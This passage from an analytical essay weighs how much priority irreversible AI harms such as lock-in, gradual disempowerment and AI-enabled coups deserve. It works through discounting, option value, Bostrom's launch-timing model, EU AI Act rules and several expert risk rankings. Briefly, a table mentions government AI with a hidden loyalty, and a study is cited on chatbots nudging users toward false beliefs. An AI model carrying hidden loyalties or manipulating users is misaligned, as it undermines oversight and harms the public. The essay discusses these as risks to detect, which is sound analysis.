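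MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. If death, defection and surprise caused most political change, removing them could end it. This reply shows that history can't rule out lock-in, but the comparison gives no reason to think that politics has a stable state to settle into. An AI-run government would also face dangers that the Soviet Union didn't, including a fault shared by every copy of the system that enforces its rules.

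Rivalry between states could also loosen entrenched control. A government that freezes its institutions may fall behind a more flexible neighbour, and dissidents can organise abroad. But rivalry doesn't always free people inside a country. One family has ruled North Korea since 1948, despite a far richer democracy next door, and nuclear weapons help protect its rulers from invasion. MacAskill argues that advanced technology could make defence this strong everywhere, and that rivals might even sign treaties enforced by AGI.

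Rivalry between states could also speed up gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to give AI more control because they fear losing to states that do. A country that accepted slower growth to keep people in charge could end up weaker than one that didn't. Rivalry makes a single worldwide regime less likely, but it may push many separate governments toward giving AI more control.

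### What would count as early evidence?

These arguments are easier to take seriously if they lead to predictions that could turn out to be wrong. The table is based partly on measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose.

| Danger | Evidence that it is growing | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Labour's share of income falls, AI spends more money without supervision, and governments respond less to voters | AI spreads widely, but people keep valuable work and still change policy through votes and strikes |
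| AI-enabled coup | One leader can instruct military or government AI without anyone else's approval, or auditors find a hidden loyalty | Several institutions control these systems, and the systems reliably refuse illegal orders in tests |
| Lock-in | A government gives AI the power to enforce rules that no legal process can change | Governments regularly replace such systems and amend the rules they enforce |

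Average wages may be a poor early warning. In one simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first part of automation because AI makes the remaining workers more productive, then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks.

Political responsiveness is a better test, because the argument predicts that governments will care less about people whose work they no longer need. Researchers could compare regions or professions that AI automates early with similar ones that it automates later. If the early group kept winning favourable policies after losing its economic importance, that would be evidence against a central step in the argument. Researchers would have to account for governments still needing everyone else's work.

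*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied a more personal kind of influence. It examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might form false beliefs, adopt values that weren't really their own, or act against the values they had. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Even a low rate can affect many people when a chatbot has millions of users, but a person who follows bad advice hasn't necessarily lost any political or economic power.

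According to the study, people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with fully independent AI. Those teams may win work because they are more efficient. If their members also increasingly defer to the AI's values, important decisions could drift away from what people want, even though a person still signs each one. A company could test for this by having some teams decide without AI and comparing their decisions with those of teams that use it, but only while it still employs people who can make the decisions themselves.

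## How much extra priority should irreversible risks get?

A government that used AI to make its rule permanent could do harm for centuries, but nobody knows whether this is possible. Court cases invented by AI do far less harm, but judges will almost certainly keep finding them in legal filings for a while. Anyone dividing a budget between such risks has to decide how much a harm's duration should count.

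### How duration changes a ranking

Suppose Risk A has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of harm a year for 2 years, and Risk B has a 2% chance of doing 10 units a year for 100 years. The expected harm is 0.9 × 20 = 18 for A and 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 for B, so B ranks slightly higher.

Economists often discount future harm, which means counting it for less the later it comes. At 3% a year, 10 units of harm count as 9.7 if they come a year from now and as only 0.5 if they come in 100 years. Discounting reverses the ranking:

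| Yearly discount rate | Risk A | Risk B | Risk B if it lasted forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 20 | Unlimited |
| 1% | 17.7 | 12.6 | 20 |
| 3% | 17.2 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

The ranking of the two risks reverses at a discount rate of only about 0.2%. At 3%, it hardly matters whether B lasts for a century or forever.

Some people discount later harm because they judge that it matters less, even if it is just as bad for those who suffer it. Others discount it because they predict that the harm will end early. If people had a 3% chance each year of ending it, B's expected harm would fall to about 6, even for someone who cared equally about every generation. Anyone who ranks B low should say which reason they are relying on, because evidence can help with the prediction but not with the value judgement.

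### What a choice is worth

Expected harm already includes duration, so giving B a bonus for being irreversible would count the same years of harm twice. A separate reason to be wary of irreversible steps is that people can't act on what they learn afterwards.

Arrow and Fisher developed this idea for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In their example, as retold in Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the authorities can either preserve a redwood forest or open it to loggers. If they preserve it, they can still allow logging once they know more about the forest's value, but they can't undo the logging if they allow it first. Claude Henry published a similar result in 1974. The value of keeping the choice open is called option value, and it underlies Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions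 that are easy to correct.

Suppose a company has an AI system that is safe with probability 0.7. If the system is safe, deploying it now gains 6. If it isn't, deploying it causes a permanent loss of 10. Waiting a year would reveal whether it is safe but cut the gain from 6 to 5.

| Choice | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2 |
| Wait, learn the truth and deploy only if the system is safe | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 |
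| Deploy now, if the company could withdraw a harmful system at a loss of 1 | 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 1 = 3.9 |
| Wait, learn nothing and deploy anyway | 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5 |

A company that only compared deploying now with never deploying would deploy now, because 1.2 is more than zero. Waiting to learn more first adds another 2.3. But if the company can withdraw the system while losing little, or if it would learn nothing by waiting, it should deploy now. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to delay only when decision-makers can learn by waiting and lose little by it.

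OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, would put the option value here at 2.3, the gain from being able to wait. Arrow and Fisher's version would be 3.0, the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) explains that postponing a decision is valuable only if the decision-maker learns in the meantime, and that the information is valuable only if the decision is still open.

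Waiting can be worthwhile even if the knowledge gained is imperfect. In the example, a test that never rejects a safe system would justify the year's delay if it caught just a quarter of the harmful ones. With perfect information, waiting would still be better even if the delay reduced the gain much more, from 6 to 2.

Some faults appear only when people use a system, however long the company waits to release it. In that case, the company could first try the system on a tenth of its customers. The trial gains 0.6 or loses 1, and if it goes well, the company deploys the system to everyone else for a delayed gain of 4.5. The expected result is 0.7 × 5.1 − 0.3 × 1, or about 3.3, almost as good as learning by waiting. This works only if a small trial limits the harm, so it doesn't work for publishing a model's weights.

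Option value can be small in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified some extra conservation, but conventional factors, such as the forests' benefits to the rest of the world, justified much more. Option value was large in a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, although only 158 people took part.

The preference for waiting also has exceptions. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that the prospect of better information never favours an irreversible step when the choice is all or nothing. When the commitment can be partial, that prospect can favour a smaller or a larger one. For example, a firm might have to buy machines before it knows what its product will sell for, but hire workers afterwards. If it expects to learn more about the price before hiring, it may buy fewer machines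 to avoid being stuck with them, or more so that it can take full advantage of a high price.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher respond in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) that the preference for waiting holds more widely than Epstein thought, and that the real exceptions are "somewhat special". Fisher had helped to invent the idea he was defending. The disagreement matters for gradual decisions, such as how many data centres to build, but not for all-or-nothing ones, such as whether to publish a model's weights.

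### Why trial and error has limits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a stronger case for prevention in *Existential Risks* (2002). An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to handle poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics through trial and error, but with an existential disaster "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so they have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it.

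Suppose people attempt 20 risky projects, each with a 5% chance of going wrong, and they would learn from the first failure how to avoid another. The chance of at least one failure is 64%. If people can survive a failure, they suffer at most one accident, but if the first failure kills everyone, nobody is left to use the lesson.

Bostrom adds that institutions built to deal with familiar disasters may not suit unprecedented ones. Reducing an existential risk benefits everyone, so each country is tempted to leave the expense to others.

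The argument doesn't show that any particular danger is likely. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which later turned out to be physically impossible. Bostrom still counts this as a risk, because people have to act on what they know at the time. The case also shows that trial and error isn't the only way to learn, since physicists could study the danger with calculations.

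The argument also does not cover every irreversible harm. Investigators can learn from a fatal plane crash, and the developer of a flawed open-weight model can avoid the same flaw in the next one. Trial and error fails completely only when the first error also destroys people's ability to respond.

### When doing nothing is irreversible too

Sunstein, a legal scholar, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. More seriously, precautions can cause lasting harm too. Burning less coal and oil may mean relying more on nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks, and nobody can recover money spent on equipment. Policymakers therefore usually face irreversible losses whichever option they choose.

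Sunstein's objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle is also a serious problem for any rule that forbids all irreversible risks. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argues that these versions, which demand regulation even when harm is unproven, are "literally paralyzing" because they forbid every option, including doing nothing.

Sunstein proposes comparing the likelihood and size of the losses on each side. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but that doesn't justify special precautions. In the AI example, waiting causes a permanent loss of 1 if the system is safe, while deploying causes a permanent loss of 10 if it isn't. The comparison supports waiting there, but could support acting if a delay did more damage.

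Some losses are hard to rank on a single scale. Sunstein argues that people who mourn an extinct species mean that it was unique and that its loss differs in kind from a loss of money, not just that it would be expensive to replace. This is a reason to describe such losses alongside a ranking instead of only counting them in its total, though it doesn't make a species infinitely valuable.

### Lives lost by waiting

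Delay can kill people, and their deaths are irreversible too. About 170,000 people die every day, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how many of them advanced AI might save. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. The surgery might kill the patient immediately, but without it the patient will eventually die of the disease.

In the simplest version, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately raises average life expectancy compared with never launching it if

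(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. That figure depends heavily on the assumed benefit and on how much people value distant years, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The next table applies Bostrom's formulas to other assumptions, with quality of life unchanged.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk, no discounting | Highest acceptable risk, discounting at 3% a year |
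|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |

Even 15% is a very high risk of extinction. But the comparison is with never launching, and people could also launch later, once the technology is safer. Bostrom's next model allows for this. If the risk starts at 50% and nobody discounts the future, the best time to launch depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk:

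| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

In this model, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about two percentage points, which offsets the deaths during that year. Waiting only adds deaths if research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if research works very fast. The same reasoning applies in the option-value example, except that waiting there reveals whether the system is safe, while here it makes the system safer.

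Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore tends to favour reaching that point quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. If tests can reveal danger, it is better to wait for good results than to launch on a fixed date. This helps only if whoever controls the launch is willing to act on the results.

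The case for speed counts only people who are already alive, and that is the best objection to it. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. If those generations got ten times as much weight as people alive today, another year's delay would need to reduce the risk by only about 0.2 percentage points, instead of two, to be worthwhile. Bostrom chose the narrower view deliberately and leaves the wider one for later work. He also says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

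Not everyone alive today wants to take the gamble either. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears being killed by AI before 65, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, and that healthy, comfortable people have more to lose than those who are old or ill.

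A pause could also become permanent. Bostrom lists many ways a pause might backfire, such as pushing research into secret or military projects, or requiring a powerful enforcement system that outlasts its purpose. People might also keep postponing the launch. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, but they are a good reason to give a pause an end date and say in advance what evidence would justify extending it. If a leading developer pauses by using up its head start on extra safety work, the pause ends on its own when a rival catches up.

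### Can a speculative future crowd out present victims?

Very long harms can dominate a ranking even when hardly any evidence supports them. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 units a year for 100 million years has an expected harm of 1,000 units without discounting, more than 50 times that of Risk A. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected harm is 1 unit. Nobody can tell these probabilities apart for an event that has never happened, so whether the victims of Risk A get any help would depend on a guess.

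Giving a risk extra priority because it is irreversible should require evidence for each step by which the harm would happen and become permanent. This is better than discounting the future, which would dismiss well-supported long-lasting harms along with speculative ones. A claim that rests on several conjectures could justify research into whether they are true long before it justifies taking money from people with documented injuries. That research would have option value because it could show whether expensive prevention is needed.

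The two concerns also compete less than the objection implies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describes researchers who want to prevent unlikely catastrophes "alongside addressing current harms", though people disagree about the balance. Some measures help with both. A company that limits what its AI agents can delete protects today's customers and also learns how to restrain more capable agents. But researchers' time and regulators' budgets are limited, so agencies that work on both concerns should publish how much they give to each.

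Reserving the word "irreversible" for the fate of civilisation would leave out people who suffer permanent harm today. Subpostmasters who went to prison can't get those years back, and a child exposed to lead may never recover the lost ability.

### The harm done before correction

A failure that corrects itself can still do more damage than one that locks in. Suppose one failure does 100 units of harm in its first month and shrinks by 5% a month. Another starts at 1 unit and grows by 5% a month. Over five years, the shrinking failure does about 1,900 units of harm and the growing one about 350. The growing failure's total takes almost eight years to catch up.

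The shrinking failure would cause most of the harm in those years, so working only on the growing one would leave most of the harm unaddressed. But by the end, the growing failure would be doing about 100 units of harm a month and still getting worse, while the shrinking one would have almost disappeared. It therefore makes sense to start on the growing failure early, while it is small, and still help the people harmed by the shrinking one. Speeding up the shrinking failure's decline from 5% to 10% a month would halve its total harm, from 2,000 units to 1,000.

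Calling a failure self-correcting can also make it less likely to be corrected. Correction depends on people doing work such as investigating complaints or testing a repair. If every regulator gives the failure low priority because they expect it to correct itself, that work may not get done and the failure may persist.

### Prevention, monitoring and repair

A single ranking can't show what kind of effort a risk needs. Take Risks A and B again, without discounting, and suppose an agency can afford one of three measures:

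- Prevention halves the chance that the harm ever starts.
- Monitoring catches 60% of cases early enough for someone to stop the harm after its first year.
- Faster repair ends the harm a year sooner than it would otherwise have ended.

| | Expected harm from Risk A | Expected harm from Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 18 | 20 |
| Prevention | 9 | 10 |
| Monitoring | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Faster repair | 9 | 19.8 |

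Faster repair halves the harm from A but barely affects B, because 99 years of harm are almost as bad as 100. Monitoring is the best measure for B, and would still beat prevention if people took 16 years to stop the harm instead of one. But monitoring only works if people can stop the harm. If B were permanent from the first day, prevention would be the only useful measure of the three. Publishing a dangerous model's weights is close to that case.

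Irreversibility is a strong reason to spend more on prevention, provided the danger is credible and prevention doesn't cause comparable harm. It is also a reason to spend more on monitoring when a harm becomes permanent gradually, as when experienced doctors lose skills and then retire. It doesn't justify neglecting repair, which can do more good per dollar when a harm is already widespread and people know how to fix it.

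The costs of the measures matter as much as their effects. If prevention cost five times as much as faster repair, the same money would do far more good repairing five failures like A than preventing one. Monitoring helps only if people act on its warnings. OpenAI's staff did not act on the alert that came two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

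## Do current laws and risk rankings take reversibility into account?

Existing rules would give little help to an agency that wanted to spend more on preventing irreversible AI harms. European law mentions reversibility, but a company's obligations rarely depend on it. A 2026 risk ranking by 272 experts barely measured it. Some newer proposals base the response on reversibility, but two assessors could apply them to the same case and reach different answers.

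### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places heavier duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Article 7 lets the European Commission add a use to the list if it is at least as risky as those already there. One of the eleven criteria for judging that risk is whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible" with available technical means.

The reversibility criterion in Article 7 of the EU AI Act will have the same result for almost every use the Commission considers adding to the high-risk list. The Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and under Article 7, outcomes that harm any of these never count as easily reversible. If a wrongly refused benefit and a wrongful deportation both violate someone's rights, neither counts as easily reversible, even if the benefit is paid a day later.

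There is a reasonable case for the exception. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) compares eleven ethical theories and notes that on a rights-based view, a violation is wrong whether or not anyone repairs it. The exception also stops companies from arguing that a later refund makes a violation minor. But with the exception, the criterion can't show which uses most need prevention.

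Other criteria in Article 7 relate more directly to the correction loop, including whether a person can override the system, whether people can realistically opt out, how much power the operator has over them, and what redress the law already offers. Subpostmasters could not opt out of Horizon and had far less power than the Post Office, so a similar AI system would do badly on these criteria.

The Act also requires companies to report "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition mentions irreversibility only for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, where the disruption must be "serious and irreversible". Read literally, the definition excludes a three-day blackout that engineers fully repair, unless the blackout also causes one of the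 other harms.

Here irreversibility does affect the reporting deadline. A company must report an irreversible infrastructure failure within two days of learning of it, compared with ten days for a death and fifteen for most other serious incidents. Death is as irreversible as any harm, so the infrastructure deadline is probably shorter mainly because a failed grid affects more people.

Most of these provisions have no practical effect yet. The rules for high-risk systems will start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

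The Commission can now enforce the duties that developers of general-purpose models have had since August 2, 2025. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. How hard a harm is to reverse is one of several features they consider when deciding whether to add another risk, so a permanent harm isn't added automatically.

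The July regulation goes further for one kind of lasting harm. It bans AI systems intended to make intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The European Union justified the ban partly by citing the "potentially serious lasting psychological and other harms" to victims. Lawmakers decided that removing the images afterwards was not enough, though the severity and scale of the abuse also influenced them.

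### Four responses to four kinds of risk

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published a scheme in November 2026 in which reversibility helps determine the response to a risk. In it, Qiao and colleagues sort risks by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on the harm's reach, duration and reversibility. The last column of the table applies their definitions to four examples.

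| Urgency | Potential consequences | Main response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly local | Rapid response | Scammers imitate officials' voices to get into victims' accounts |
| Lower | Widespread and gradual | Long-term monitoring | Young people find fewer jobs in industries that use AI heavily |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Safeguards before deployment | A model helps someone design a dangerous pathogen |
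| Lower | Local and easily corrected | Routine management | A shop's chatbot quotes the wrong refund |

The employment example shows why monitoring can be sensible. Qiao and colleagues cite a Bank of Korea finding that employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of that decline. The bank could not separate AI's effect from other causes, such as changes in how companies hire, so better data would help the government choose a remedy.

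Monitoring a problem before acting on it is riskier when the delay makes it harder to respond. For example, hospitals can reverse doctors' loss of skill only while doctors who could teach the skill are still working, so the problem is more urgent than it might look.

The scheme sets no numerical thresholds for either dimension. It also combines reach, duration and reversibility but has no rule for cases where they conflict. A single patient's death, for example, is permanent but local, so it doesn't clearly fit any of the four rows.

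Election risks are also hard to place. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video falsely showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. The platform removed it after people reported it, which suggests that rapid response is the right approach. But elections are hard to rerun, so another assessor could reasonably call for safeguards before deployment. Qiao and colleagues accept that a risk's place can change, and recommend regular reviews.

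### What 272 experts ranked

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

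Each expert rated severity only for risks they knew well, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies take no extra precautions, then that they take practical, cost-effective ones.

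| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no extra precautions | Chance of catastrophe, practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

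The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if no extra precautions are taken. These estimates are opinions rather than measured frequencies. The panelists specialize in AI risk and may be more worried than other experts. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

The severity scale hardly accounts for how long a harm lasts or whether recovery is possible. It covers ten areas of harm but grades reversibility only for environmental damage, from minor, reversible damage to irreversible damage and worse. It also lists "Authoritarian lock-in" at the top level for harm to democracy. For most other areas, the scale counts deaths, dollars or people affected, so a $100 billion loss gets the same rating whether the economy recovers in two years or never.

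The five highest average severities differ by only 0.05 points, so a small adjustment for duration could change their order. If the catastrophes in the table all did the same harm per year, concentration of power would pass dangerous capabilities in expected catastrophic harm once its effects lasted a fifth longer (21.5 ÷ 18.0 ≈ 1.19). One expert on the panel thought concentration of power involved "self-reinforcing dynamics that are difficult to reverse".

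That isn't a reason to rank attacks lower, because any deaths they cause are permanent even if the attack ends quickly. The better reason to rank concentration of power higher is that it could also remove people's ability to correct other harms.

Overreliance on AI might rise in the ranking too. It ranked 20th for severity, but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts' concerns may include things the severity scale misses. The two lists also came from different groups of experts, because experts could pick risks outside their own field.

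Khan and Prithula rank eleven kinds of harm by irreversibility, but their categories are too coarse to establish which harms are hardest to reverse. They put environmental harm first and financial harm last, which seems reasonable, but the category they put third, "physical or medical harm", includes both a bruise and a death. Several comments in their table also describe the wrong kind of harm. For example, the comment beside physical infrastructure is about data breaches.

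### Where should repair give way to prevention?

In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define when a severe risk from their models would become intolerable. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) proposed thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, deception and discrimination. They argue that policies should prevent intolerable harms, not just respond to them. For weapons of mass destruction, a model crosses their threshold if it is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as the internet and technical manuals.

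Their definition of an intolerable risk depends on how severe the harm is, not on whether it is permanent. Reversibility matters more when they discuss safety margins. Because nobody can recall published weights, they suggest a stricter limit for open-weight models, perhaps halfway to the ability of a human expert.

Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would agree, but some of their advice leaves room for disagreement. Suppose people using a model score 8 points higher on a test of dangerous skills than people using only the internet, with a plausible range of 1 to 15 points. If the limit is 10, the model passes when evaluators compare the average with the limit, but fails when they compare the top of the range. Raman and colleagues allow either comparison, though they recommend a larger study when the range crosses the limit.

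Duseja (2026), in *Beyond Remediation*, makes reversibility decisive. The proposed "Systemic Irreversibility Baseline" marks where repair stops being enough. A harm crosses it by meeting three conditions: nobody can restore what it damaged, it changes trust or institutions' standing across many decisions, and it spreads faster than anyone can contain it. Duseja then matches the response to the harm:

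| Kind of harm | Response |
|---|---|
| People can restore what was lost | Ordinary repair and product-safety rules |
| Irreversible but local | Strict liability, under which the company pays even if it was not careless |
| Irreversible and systemic | Precautions built into the product, such as human oversight and labels showing where content came from |
| Job losses from AI that works as intended | Economic policy, such as retraining |

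This is the clearest link between reversibility and response in any of these schemes, but the conditions fit misinformation better than physical dangers. A pathogen designed with AI could kill people and spread faster than anyone could contain it. The harm would still fall short of the baseline unless it also damaged trust or institutions, and strict liability would be a poor substitute for prevention.

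The time limit is also vague. Duseja calls a harm effectively irreversible if nobody can restore an equivalent state within "governance-relevant time horizons". The Antarctic ozone layer should recover around 2066, which is far too late for a government facing an election but within the period a treaty can cover.

### Would two assessors agree?

Suppose a government's AI system wrongly accuses 5,000 people of benefit fraud. A year later the agency repays all the money, but some of the accused have already lost their homes. Two careful assessors could read the case as follows:

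| Scheme | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 7 | Not easily reversible, because it affects fundamental rights | The same |
| Qiao and colleagues | Rapid response, because the harm is confined to one programme | Safeguards before deployment, because lost homes are hard to restore |
| Saeri and colleagues' severity scale | Level 2, severe restrictions on thousands of people's rights | Level 3, widespread violations of thousands of people's rights |
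| Raman and colleagues | No threshold crossed, because error rates are similar for men and women | Discrimination threshold crossed, because immigrants face far more errors |
| Duseja | Ordinary repair, because the agency repaid the money | Strict liability, because nobody restored the homes |

The assessors agree on Article 7 only because the law settles the question. Their ratings on the severity scale differ for reasons unrelated to reversibility, and the repayment wouldn't change either rating. Real assessors may do no better, since MIT's two expert reviewers agreed only weakly on the severity of incidents.

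Duseja provides a scoring guide to make classifications more consistent, but bases the proposal on existing research and a comparison of laws rather than a trial with assessors. Before adopting a scheme, a regulator could run such a trial cheaply by giving two teams the same 20 past cases and comparing their answers.

Assessors would probably agree more often if they rated each loss separately. In the benefits case, both could say that the agency repaid the money but the families didn't get their homes back. They could also record how long repayment took and how many families found somewhere else to live. The agency could then speed up refunds for future errors and require a person to check the evidence before anyone loses their home over an accusation.
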